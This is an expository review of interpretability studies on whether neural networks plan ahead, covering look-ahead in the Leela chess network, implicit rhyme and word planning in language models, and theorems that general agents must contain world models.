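The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and holds 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which copy information from one square to another. A feed-forward step then processes each square separately. The score of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

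### Three tests on one position

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), uses one puzzle as its running example. White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. They wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

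Jenner and colleagues looked for puzzles that simple rules were unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 from Lichess and dropped those in which a much smaller network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the winning side's moves at least 50 per cent, which left about 22,500. In 83 per cent of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The results therefore apply to hard, forcing positions, and how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game remains unknown.

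The first test was *activation patching*, a causal intervention that copies activations from one run of the network into another. The researchers made a small change to the position, here on h6, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's choice. They ran Leela on both versions. Then they ran it on the original again, replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed version, and let the later layers run as normal. If the knight move becomes much less likely, that square carried information the network needed.

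In the early layers, the important square was h6, where the two positions differ. In the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands. In the middle layers it was h4, which matters only for the rook move that follows the knight move. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

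An attention head has a weight for every ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in all, which sets how much information one square receives from the other. To test how information gets from h4 to g6, the researchers zeroed the one weight in head 12 of layer 12 through which g6 receives information from h4. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, the equivalent change lowered the log odds by over 1.5 (a drop in probability from 50 per cent to 18, for example). Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. This route is clearly important in some positions, but removing it did less damage in most puzzles, so it can't be the only one.

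Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after it moves. The researchers found 29 whose weights follow the lines along which rooks move, with similar sets of 22 for knights and 27 for bishops. In the example, they would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to d4, so that the network could still represent the rook's move but not the checkmate it gives. This kind of change lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles whose winning line continues past the third move.

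The last test was a probe. It takes the activations at g6 and compares them with those at each square in turn:

score of a square = (U × activations at that square) · (V × activations at g6)

Training sets the values in tables U and V. The probe then predicts that the third move will land on the highest-scoring square, which should be h4. The probe was right in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent as the accuracy for predicting the best move two turns ahead, but the detailed results show that this figure is for the landing square only. A separate probe predicts the square the piece moves from.

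Together, the tests are strong evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it, but they don't show how it finds that move. A network trained on many knight sacrifices followed by a rook check could have learned to mark h4 as soon as it recognised the pattern. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

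### How far ahead, and in which positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines and found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth. The evidence is fairly good for the fifth move but thin for the seventh, where patching had only a small effect and the probe did only slightly better than on an untrained network. Seven moves is therefore the furthest look-ahead anyone has detected and shouldn't be taken as Leela's usual range.

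The results also depend heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head 12 of layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves elsewhere, as in the example with the knight and the rook. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head matters much. The fifth move has a strong influence if it follows two such captures in a row, but hardly any if it just recaptures a piece. Head 12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in its layer matters more when it doesn't. A judge who tested only sacrifices that lead to mate would get an exaggerated idea of how the network works in general.

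A network may not use a move that can be decoded from its activations, so decoding and use need separate tests. Cruz could decode the landing squares of the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect when the player's own moves landed elsewhere. The network may use the replies in a way that patching does not detect, or it may represent them without needing them.

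### Whether the network compares lines

Cruz looked for puzzles with two plausible lines, A and B, to test whether the network compares them. The network had to give each first move a probability of at least 30 per cent and be confident about how each line continued. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles met all the conditions, and each published result is based on between 36 and 111 of them.

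Damaging the activations at the square of B's first move made the network more likely to choose A, and vice versa. Damaging the square of B's third move often did the same. The network therefore has information about how both lines continue, and that information can affect its choice.

This is weaker evidence of comparison than it looks, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100 per cent. Suppose A and B start at 50 per cent each and damage to B halves B's weight. A then rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67 per cent, even if the network's assessment of A hasn't changed. Cruz also reports that head 12 of layer 12 seems to handle the two lines independently when both involve the kind of sacrifice it responds to. Scoring two lines independently and choosing the higher score could still count as comparing alternatives, provided each score reflects where its line leads. The effect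 of the third moves suggests that the scores do reflect this, at least sometimes. But Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solved inside, wrong in the output

Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved, so their data could not include cases where the network found the right line but played a different move. Sandmann and colleagues looked for such cases in the same network.

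They read a move from every layer, using a version of the *logit lens*. For layer 6, for example, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the normal policy output. The policies read from deeper layers played better chess. In a tournament between them, the rating rose from 609 at layer 0 to 993 at layer 5, then only to 1,082 at layer 10, before reaching 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the whole network.

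The table follows one puzzle in which Black can force checkmate in two by taking on f1 with the queen.

| Choice read after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Layer 0 | 46% | 24% | under 1% |
| Layer 6 | 48% | 31% | under 1% |
| Layer 11 | 60% | 23% | under 1% |
| Layer 12 | 88% | 3% | under 1% |
| Layer 13 | 31% | 3% | 2% |
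| Final output | 6% | under 1% | 37% |

The network would play the quiet queen move to c8, although capturing on f1 with the queen wins. Its value output, which estimates the chances of winning, gives Black a 99.8 per cent chance after that capture and no more than 0.3 per cent after any other move. Running the network on each position one move ahead, as the chess study that used Stockfish's assessments did, would therefore find the right move.

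Sandmann and colleagues call such cases *forgotten puzzles*. They selected them in nearly the same way as the earlier study, but kept only puzzles where some intermediate layer chose the right move, the final output did not, and the network found the rest of the line once given the first move. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks, but the causal tests cover only this one.

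An intermediate layer can give the right answer without look-ahead. In the table, the winning capture already has 46 per cent at layer 0, but a losing capture has 24 per cent, which suggests a general tendency to capture with the queen. With more than a dozen layers to choose from, one will also sometimes be right by luck.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important in the middle layers. Look-ahead was present by their criterion in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching; a random square would meet that criterion 5 per cent of the time. The probe for the third move reached 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. In the example, zeroing the single weight in head 12 of layer 12 cut the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8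 to 1.0 per cent.

They also checked whether the intermediate answer depended on look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Zeroing that one weight made the right move lose first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when they zeroed all the other weights in the head. Also zeroing the matching weight in a second head raised the figure from 29.9 to 44.4 per cent. These are lower bounds on how often the answer depended on look-ahead, because the information can take other routes, but simpler rules may still have produced many of the intermediate answers.

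The paper's summary, that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it", is therefore a little too strong. Look-ahead has not been shown to produce the solution in every forgotten puzzle. Where look-ahead does operate, it still raises the final probability of the right move, so the network uses the solution, but not enough to make that move its first choice.

### What outweighs the look-ahead

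Sandmann and colleagues tested whether training had taught the network the wrong answers to the forgotten puzzles. For each puzzle, they ran the search that would have supplied the training target. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the right move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The network had probably not been trained on them, and seems to have carried over a preference that works well in other positions.

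That preference appears to be for safe play. In 68.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network replaced the solution, usually a check or a capture, with a quiet move. To trace the source of this preference, the researchers used the hand-written evaluation in an old version of Stockfish, which scores features such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much each legal move would change a feature, then averaged the changes, weighted by the probability each layer gave the move. If a layer gives 60 per cent to a move that adds 20 points of king safety and 40 per cent to one that removes 10, its average is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. The early and middle layers favoured attack, and the late layers shifted towards protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

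They then pushed against this shift, which is called *steering*. From 10,000 positions in ordinary computer games, they worked out the direction v in which a change to the activations most increases the average for reducing the opponent's threats. After layer 13, they moved the activations h at every square the opposite way:

h′ = h − 0.5 × s × v

Here s is the typical size of the activations in that layer, and v has length 1. With this one change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose the setting.

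On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129, which raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.5 per cent. It also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Those puzzles had no visible answer to recover, so part of the effect may be bolder play. Bolder play suits these tests because the solution begins with a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

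Sandmann and colleagues anticipated this objection. They found that features closely tied to such moves tended to steer better, but features for the opponent's threats worked much better than expected from that tie alone. Random directions had far less effect. Steering as early as layer 2 also recovered many forgotten puzzles, and about three quarters of the gain appeared only in the final layer, which is expected if steering weakens a late override. There is good evidence that safe play is a major cause, though nobody has yet described the mechanism in detail.

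Removing the final layer would be a mistake. It adds about 600 rating points, and on the solved puzzles layer 13 alone would choose the right first move only 76.7 per cent of the time. Leela's search program also corrects most of the errors. With a limit of 800 positions per move, the full program finds the right first move in 97.8 per cent of forgotten puzzles. A judge should therefore test the network as people will use it, because errors that search would normally correct will reach the user if the network plays alone.

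### Which claims the studies support

| Claim | Jenner and colleagues | Cruz | Sandmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later moves can be decoded | Yes, the third move | Yes for the fifth, barely for the seventh | Yes, even when the output is wrong |
| The network uses them | Yes | Yes, in some types of position | Yes, even when the output is wrong |
| It compares alternatives | Not tested | Some evidence | Not tested |
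| They determine the action | Not shown: wrong answers excluded | Not shown | Not always |

Several kinds of test now support the first two claims. Comparison needs a better experiment. Researchers would change only where one line leads, keep its first move looking equally attractive, and check whether the network switches to the other line. In the Sokoban network, researchers can see competing routes and watch the losing ones disappear, but nobody has yet traced such a process in Leela.

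Testing whether a plan determines the action requires cases in which the two disagree. The first Leela study required a correct answer before looking inside the network, which is a sensible way to find look-ahead but can't show how often something overrides it. That rate can't be calculated from the selected sets of 8,648 and 23,601 puzzles either. The steering results imply that roughly 450 of the 10,000 puzzles in the general set, or between 4 and 5 per cent, were forgotten ones. This figure applies only to puzzles, where the best move is often a sacrifice. An overseer relying on Leela's plans would need the rate for ordinary games. They would also need to know which layer to read, since a confident forecast from layer 12 would have been wrong in the example with the queen.

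## Telling planning from improvisation in language models

A language model writes one token at a time and does about the same amount of computation for each. Training adjusts its weights to predict the next token, with no separate reward for planning ahead. Yet the model can write a couplet whose second line makes sense and rhymes with the first. It might choose the rhyme word before starting the second line and write towards it, or it might write whatever fits and look for a rhyme only near the end. Either method could produce the same couplet.

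In the Sokoban and chess networks, researchers could look for a later move square by square, but text has no board. The usual design for a language model, the transformer, does keep the activations for every token so far, and attention heads let later tokens draw on them. A plan for the end of a line could therefore sit at the last word of the previous line, at the line break, or at any word in between. (Some models also write out a plan before they answer. The studies below concern plans that never appear in the text.)

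### Useful now or useful later

Even a network that only predicts the next token can learn to prepare for later ones. When it makes an error at the tenth token, training slightly adjusts everything that contributed to the error, including what the network computed at the third token.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways a network's activations at earlier tokens can help it predict later ones. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the present token. With *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what helps with the present token, which also happens to help later. To tell these apart, they trained some networks "myopically", blocking the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier tokens. This training doesn't reward pre-caching,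 so if a myopic network performs as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to reach that performance.

The first test used an invented task that rewards pre-caching. At each position the network receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the answer is x. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network cannot easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up when the switch is on. The ordinary networks learned to do this. With the switch on at only 1 per cent of positions, the ordinary network had a scaled error of 0.096 and the myopic one 1.10, while always answering zero would give 1.26. The ordinary network computed the sines in advance even though, at that setting, about 90 per cent of them are never needed (0.99¹⁰ is 0.904).

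On real text, the results for GPT-2 suggested mostly breadcrumbs. Pre-caching increased with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters. Both models are now small and old, so the distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs is still more useful than these measurements.

Pre-caching isn't the same as planning. A model that stores a sine for later use is preparing without planning, because the stored value has no effect on the present output. Conversely, a model that represents "accountant" when it writes "an" is planning, because it uses the later word to choose the present one. Since representing "accountant" helps with the present token, even a myopic network would have a reason to do it, and Wu and colleagues would have to count it as a breadcrumb.

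### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from an experiment Anthropic published in 2025 on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To interpret the model's activations, the researchers trained a separate network to rewrite them as a much longer list of numbers, called *features*, most of which are zero at any moment. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. Features for the rhyming sound were active at the word "it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, these features had activated others for "rabbit" and "habit".

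When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, because "like a starving" leads naturally to an animal, not a habit. The "rabbit" features also fed into features that promote comparisons, so they helped produce the word "like" before the rhyme.

The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", in which the mention of a meadow leads up to the colour. In a limerick about a bot, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", in which no earlier word leads up to "green". The 70 per cent figure counts only last words, so it doesn't measure how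 often the rest of the line led up to them.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce it. Later work has therefore used models whose weights are public.

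### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen count a word as planned only if it shapes the words before it. They studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their clearest example is the prompt "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The next token should be "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant".

In the 14B model, features for accounting are active at the final "is". They activate features that promote words beginning with "acc". Those "acc" features then activate features that promote "an", and the model writes "an".

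The full test had 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, of which 105 needed "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80 per cent right.

Given the right article, every model produced the expected noun more than 60 per cent of the time, so the small models' failures were not due to an inability to predict the noun. In a second task, which involved working out how many animals were left after some had gone, the small models could produce "there are 1 dog". They had computed the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb.

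To test whether the features mattered, the researchers set them to zero in cases the model had got right, and "an" became less likely. In cases the model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features by five did not help. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", as with "biologist", probably because "a" is the default and needs no plan. Testing only such professions would therefore show almost no effect.

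The "accountant" features promote "an" mostly through the features for choosing an article, rather than directly because the two words so often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only direct influence was possible, the effects became much weaker. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is hard to believe of "is 1" in the counting task.

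So the 14B model plans, but only one word beyond the next. But on a Spanish version of the task, few planning features were active, and no model chose "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that needed it. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with common tasks, and have no general planning mechanism.

### Looking back at the end of the line

Completing a couplet requires planning further ahead, and the same models do much less of it. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines to complete. The 14B model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but it did little planning when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line end became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. When the researchers turned these features up early, most of the models rhymed more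 than two words too soon, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

This is mostly improvisation in which the model looks back at earlier text at the right moment. To test for planning as well, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The 14B model then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and the words in between changed too.

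But the new words did not make the new rhyme more likely. The researchers took the lines written with and without the change, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often from either version. Changed words are therefore weak evidence of planning, because a disturbance can alter a sentence without making it lead towards a particular rhyme.

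In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had a feature for a particular word, such as "night", shortly before they wrote "in the night". This would count as planning a phrase. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14B model rarely plans several tokens ahead.

### Planning and improvising in the same program

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gives a procedure for detecting planning without guessing how far ahead a plan reaches. For each token in a finished text, the procedure checks whether some feature was already contributing to a later token. To count as planning, the feature must pass two tests. First, it must promote a specific later token, which the researchers check by computing the tokens it would make more likely if it acted directly on the output. Second, suppressing it early must change the next token and at least one token in between, and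 remove the later token from the text. A feature that passes the first test but matters only when the model is about to produce that token counts as improvisation. If suppression produces nonsense, the researchers leave the case undecided.

They ran this on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. When given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed both tests. Instead, features for the sound of "grab it" and for compulsion ("had to") seem to have combined at the last moment to produce "habit".

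The same model sometimes planned when writing computer programs. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as 1 because it counts from 0. After naming the list, the model could either close the bracket, which would sort by the first item, or write a comma and specify the second. It wrote the comma, and a feature promoting the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket and the program failed its test.

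Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, the procedure labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. The labels are a simplification, because the model switched between planning and improvising within a single task and even from one token to the next. The version of Gemma without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. In one failure, it had plans for both the right formula and a wrong one at the same time, and suppressing the wrong plan led it to the right answer.

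This procedure has a strict requirement for finding a specific later word, but it requires only that the words in between change. The Qwen-3 couplets show why requiring only a change is not enough. The comma is stronger evidence than the criterion requires, because a program that ends in a closing bracket has no place for the "1".

### Where the rhyme is stored

Unlike the word "accountant", a rhyme has a sound that the prompt already determines. A model can therefore store "rhymes with fright" without having chosen a word. If researchers change the activations at "fright" and the rhyme changes, they may have changed only the model's record of which sound to match. Changing the activations at the line break is a more interesting test, because the line break has no sound of its own.

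Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. The probe results alone suggest that the large models all prepare a rhyme at the line break.

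Ma and Rui then swapped activations between pairs of prompts, such as two whose first lines end in "fright" and "fear". They replaced the activations at one position in every layer and counted how often the model switched to the other rhyme.

| Model | Swap at the last word of line one | Swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
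| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the line break. The other models had rhyme information there but kept using the rhyme word itself. In Gemma-3 27B, the influence moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads carry most of it. Swapping only what these heads copy from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for swapping everything at the line break in the best single layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and success in that best layer ranged from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between a large effect and almost none is clear.

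Hanna and Ameisen also found, in a different task, that models made little use of information a probe could decode. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. But when the researchers replaced all the activations at that position with those from another prompt, the model switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10 per cent of the time. The wording before the animal didn't set it up either, since "a small, curious" could lead to a fox or almost anything else.

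### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues are much more generous, concluding that implicit planning is "universal" and begins in models with 1B parameters. They tested 23 open models of up to 32B parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they took the average activations at the end of lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for the other. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token. This changed the rhyme in all 23 models when they did it at the last word, but had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B when they did it at the line break.

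Maar and colleagues largely agree with Ma and Rui on location but, unlike them, treat a change at the last word as evidence of a plan. The model may simply be looking up a different sound when it reaches the end of the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect in four couplets to two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line. Those heads usually matter only towards the end of the second line, much like the look back that Hanna and Ameisen describe.

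The stronger evidence comes from the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers took second lines that the models had written and removed both the last word and the first line of the couplet, so that nothing showed that the line came from a couplet. All 23 models still supplied the right rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have been leading to it. Lines written while a model was being steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

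A difference in method may explain why this result appears to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's, although both studies tested Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while the model completed the line. Under that steering, a model that can find a rhyme at the last moment will succeed whatever the earlier words are, which could hide a small amount of preparation. Maar and colleagues did not steer during completion, so their test is more sensitive. But it may also overstate planning, because lines that end in "night" or "light" tend to share subjects as well as a sound, and the average difference between two rhymes could partly reflect subject. The most plausible reading is that many models prepare slightly for the rhyme in the last few words, and that few commit to a rhyming word at the start of the line.

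Maar and colleagues could shift the choice between "a" and "an" in every model by steering at the question mark, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always wrote "a". Steering shows that the upcoming noun can influence the article, but the model's own activations may be too weak to have that effect.

| Study | Models | Evidence about the words in between | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Selected examples lead to the new word | Plans in about half the poems |
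| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | New words no better for the new rhyme | Plans one word ahead, rarely further |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B | Words must change | Improvises the couplet, mixes both in programs |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Line leads to the rhyme by itself | Plans from 1B |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Not tested | Only Gemma-3 27B relies on the line break |

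Size explains some of these differences but not all. Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B are larger than Gemma-3 27B, yet they make almost no use of the line break. Nobody has yet explained why Gemma differs. Among the open models, the evidence for planning a rhyme is strongest for Gemma. Two teams changed its rhyme by intervening at the line break, and Maar and colleagues also found that the words between the line break and the rhyme changed to fit.

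How much information a model's activations contain about later tokens also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured this for each token, using activations from before the model started writing. In text generated from an artificial grammar, the information dropped off quickly after the first few tokens. In path-finding, where a good first step depends on the destination, the activations contained much more information about later tokens. Like a probe, this measure can't show that the model used the information.

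The newest study, *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), tried to replicate Anthropic's result in open models. Steering had its effect at one position, but steering in any direction has its strongest effect there, and only the size of the effect was specific to the feature. This weakens one of Anthropic's arguments, that its interventions worked only at the line break. The researchers also swapped activations directly, without using features, and again found nothing at the line break. They describe planning there as "not recovered" rather than "refuted", and withdrew an earlier claim that the models choose the rhyme only as they write it. This caution is right, because they estimate that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models they tested.

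No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a frontier model from the second half of 2026, and the open models are a poor guide to what one would find. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still continues from the correct "an" in the training text. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing has to continue from its own "a", so this training may do more to encourage planning. Frontier models receive a lot of this training, but whether it has this effect is unknown.

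### A sequence of tests

A good first test of whether a model plans the ends of its couplets is to try to decode the second line's rhyme word from the model's activations at the line break, using many different first lines. The probe has to predict the word and not just the sound, since the sound is already in the prompt. If the first line ends in "fright", the second could end in "night", "light" or "sight", so a probe that predicts which one the model will write is detecting information that the first line doesn't contain. A failure is inconclusive, because the plan may be represented elsewhere in the model.

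She should then test whether the model relies on the line break position by replacing the activations there with those from a couplet with another rhyme, while leaving the last word of the first line unchanged. The change should be about as large as the differences that occur naturally between prompts. If it takes a much larger change to alter the rhyme, the model may have the necessary connections without normally using them.

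If the rhyme changes, the judge next checks the words before it in the line. The judge removes the first line and the final word, stops intervening, and lets the model finish the line. Lines written after the swap should lead to the new rhyme more often than the original lines do. The check is simpler for shorter tasks like "an accountant", because only one earlier word has to change and everyone agrees which form is right.

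All of these results need a comparison with something that has no plan. For the intervention, this can be a random change of the same size at the same position. For the words in between, the judge can make the same model improvise. She asks it for a line on the same subject without mentioning rhyme, cuts off the last word, and only then asks for a word that rhymes. The model can't have planned those lines around the rhyme, although their subject may still make some rhymes more likely than others. If the model's ordinary couplets do no better than these when she removes the first line, she has no evidence that it was writing towards the rhyme, even if a probe can easily read the rhyme at the line break.

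## Inferring a world model or a goal from success

An observer who sees a policy succeed at hundreds of different tasks might infer that it has a model of how its environment works and that it is pursuing the goals it keeps reaching. Both inferences go beyond what the observer has seen. A theorem now supports the first, within limits, but experiments have shown that the second can be badly wrong.

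### A theorem about general agents

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a system could behave intelligently by responding to what it observes, without an internal model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set out to prove that a sufficiently general agent must learn such a model.

The proof applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has a fixed probability P of leading to each possible next state. In the theorem, a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

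The agent receives a goal and responds with actions. A goal may be to reach a single state or to complete a sequence of up to n sub-goals in a set order, and it may offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be either to repair a faulty machine, which takes many steps, or to find an engineer and report the fault. The theorem assumes that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't choose its actions at random, but it makes no assumptions about the agent's design or training.

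From such an agent's choices alone, anyone can estimate every P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0) at goals with up to 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent with a δ of 0.5 if it can handle goals with up to 101 sub-goals. So even an unreliable agent must encode a good model if it can handle long enough goals.

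The bound is much less useful for rare events. For the perfect agent with 51 sub-goals, the bound allows an error of 0.02 when P is 0.01, which is twice P. The theorem therefore doesn't show that this agent can distinguish an action that causes an accident once in a hundred times from one that never does.

### Reading probabilities from bets

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch 30 per cent of the time. The agent has to pull the lever ten times, and with its first move it bets either that the hatch will open at most r times or that it will open more than r times. The experimenter repeats the offer with different values of r.

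| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | More than r |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | More than r |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | More than r |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | At most r |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | At most r |

The experimenter sees only which bet the agent takes. A perfect agent switches at r = 3, which it would do only if the hatch opened between about 26 and 36 per cent of the time. With a hundred pulls, it would switch at r = 30, which narrows the range to 29.6 to 30.6 per cent. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

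The point at which an imperfect agent switches bets is less exact. If δ is 0.4, the agent can take any bet at least 60 per cent as good as the better one. At r = 2 it may take either, because 38.3 is 62 per cent of 61.7. At r = 3 it must take the better one, because 35.0 is only 54 per cent of 65.0.

Real agents will fail at some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where every agent failed some goals at every length. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the method tolerates some failures, although the environment was tiny.

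*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the theorem also covers agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose at random. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising. The extended theorem also requires less generality from the agent. But the either-or goals in the original proof test whether an agent can judge which of two events is more likely, and hardly test whether it moves intelligently. A policy that is excellent at reaching places might be very bad at these judgements, and we could then infer little about it from the theorem. Applying the theorem to a real system therefore requires testing the system on goals of this kind, not just counting its successes.

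### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The bound is useless when n is 1, so Richens and colleagues treat that case separately. Their *myopic* agent is perfect at any goal that its next action can achieve, and has no guaranteed ability beyond that. They prove that no procedure can use such an agent's choices to narrow down the probabilities at all.

Suppose two buttons have identical effects. An agent that always presses the left one does as well as possible at every immediate goal. It would behave the same way whether the buttons opened a door 1 per cent or 99 per cent of the time. Even when the buttons differ, the agent only has to pick the better one, not estimate how likely either is to work.

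The agent that follows stored values through the grid is not myopic in this sense, because its goal is eight steps away. The result for myopic agents therefore doesn't show that this agent doesn't need a model. The main theorem doesn't apply to it either, because it has learned to reach only one goal.

### Information that the policy never consults

Suppose the agent instead learns a separate table of values for each of the grid's 26 open squares, so it can go to any of them. With a discount of 0.9, a square one step from the goal has a value of 0.9. Two squares are therefore neighbours exactly when one has a value of 0.9 in the other's table. A researcher could list all such pairs and draw the complete map, including the wall and both gaps.

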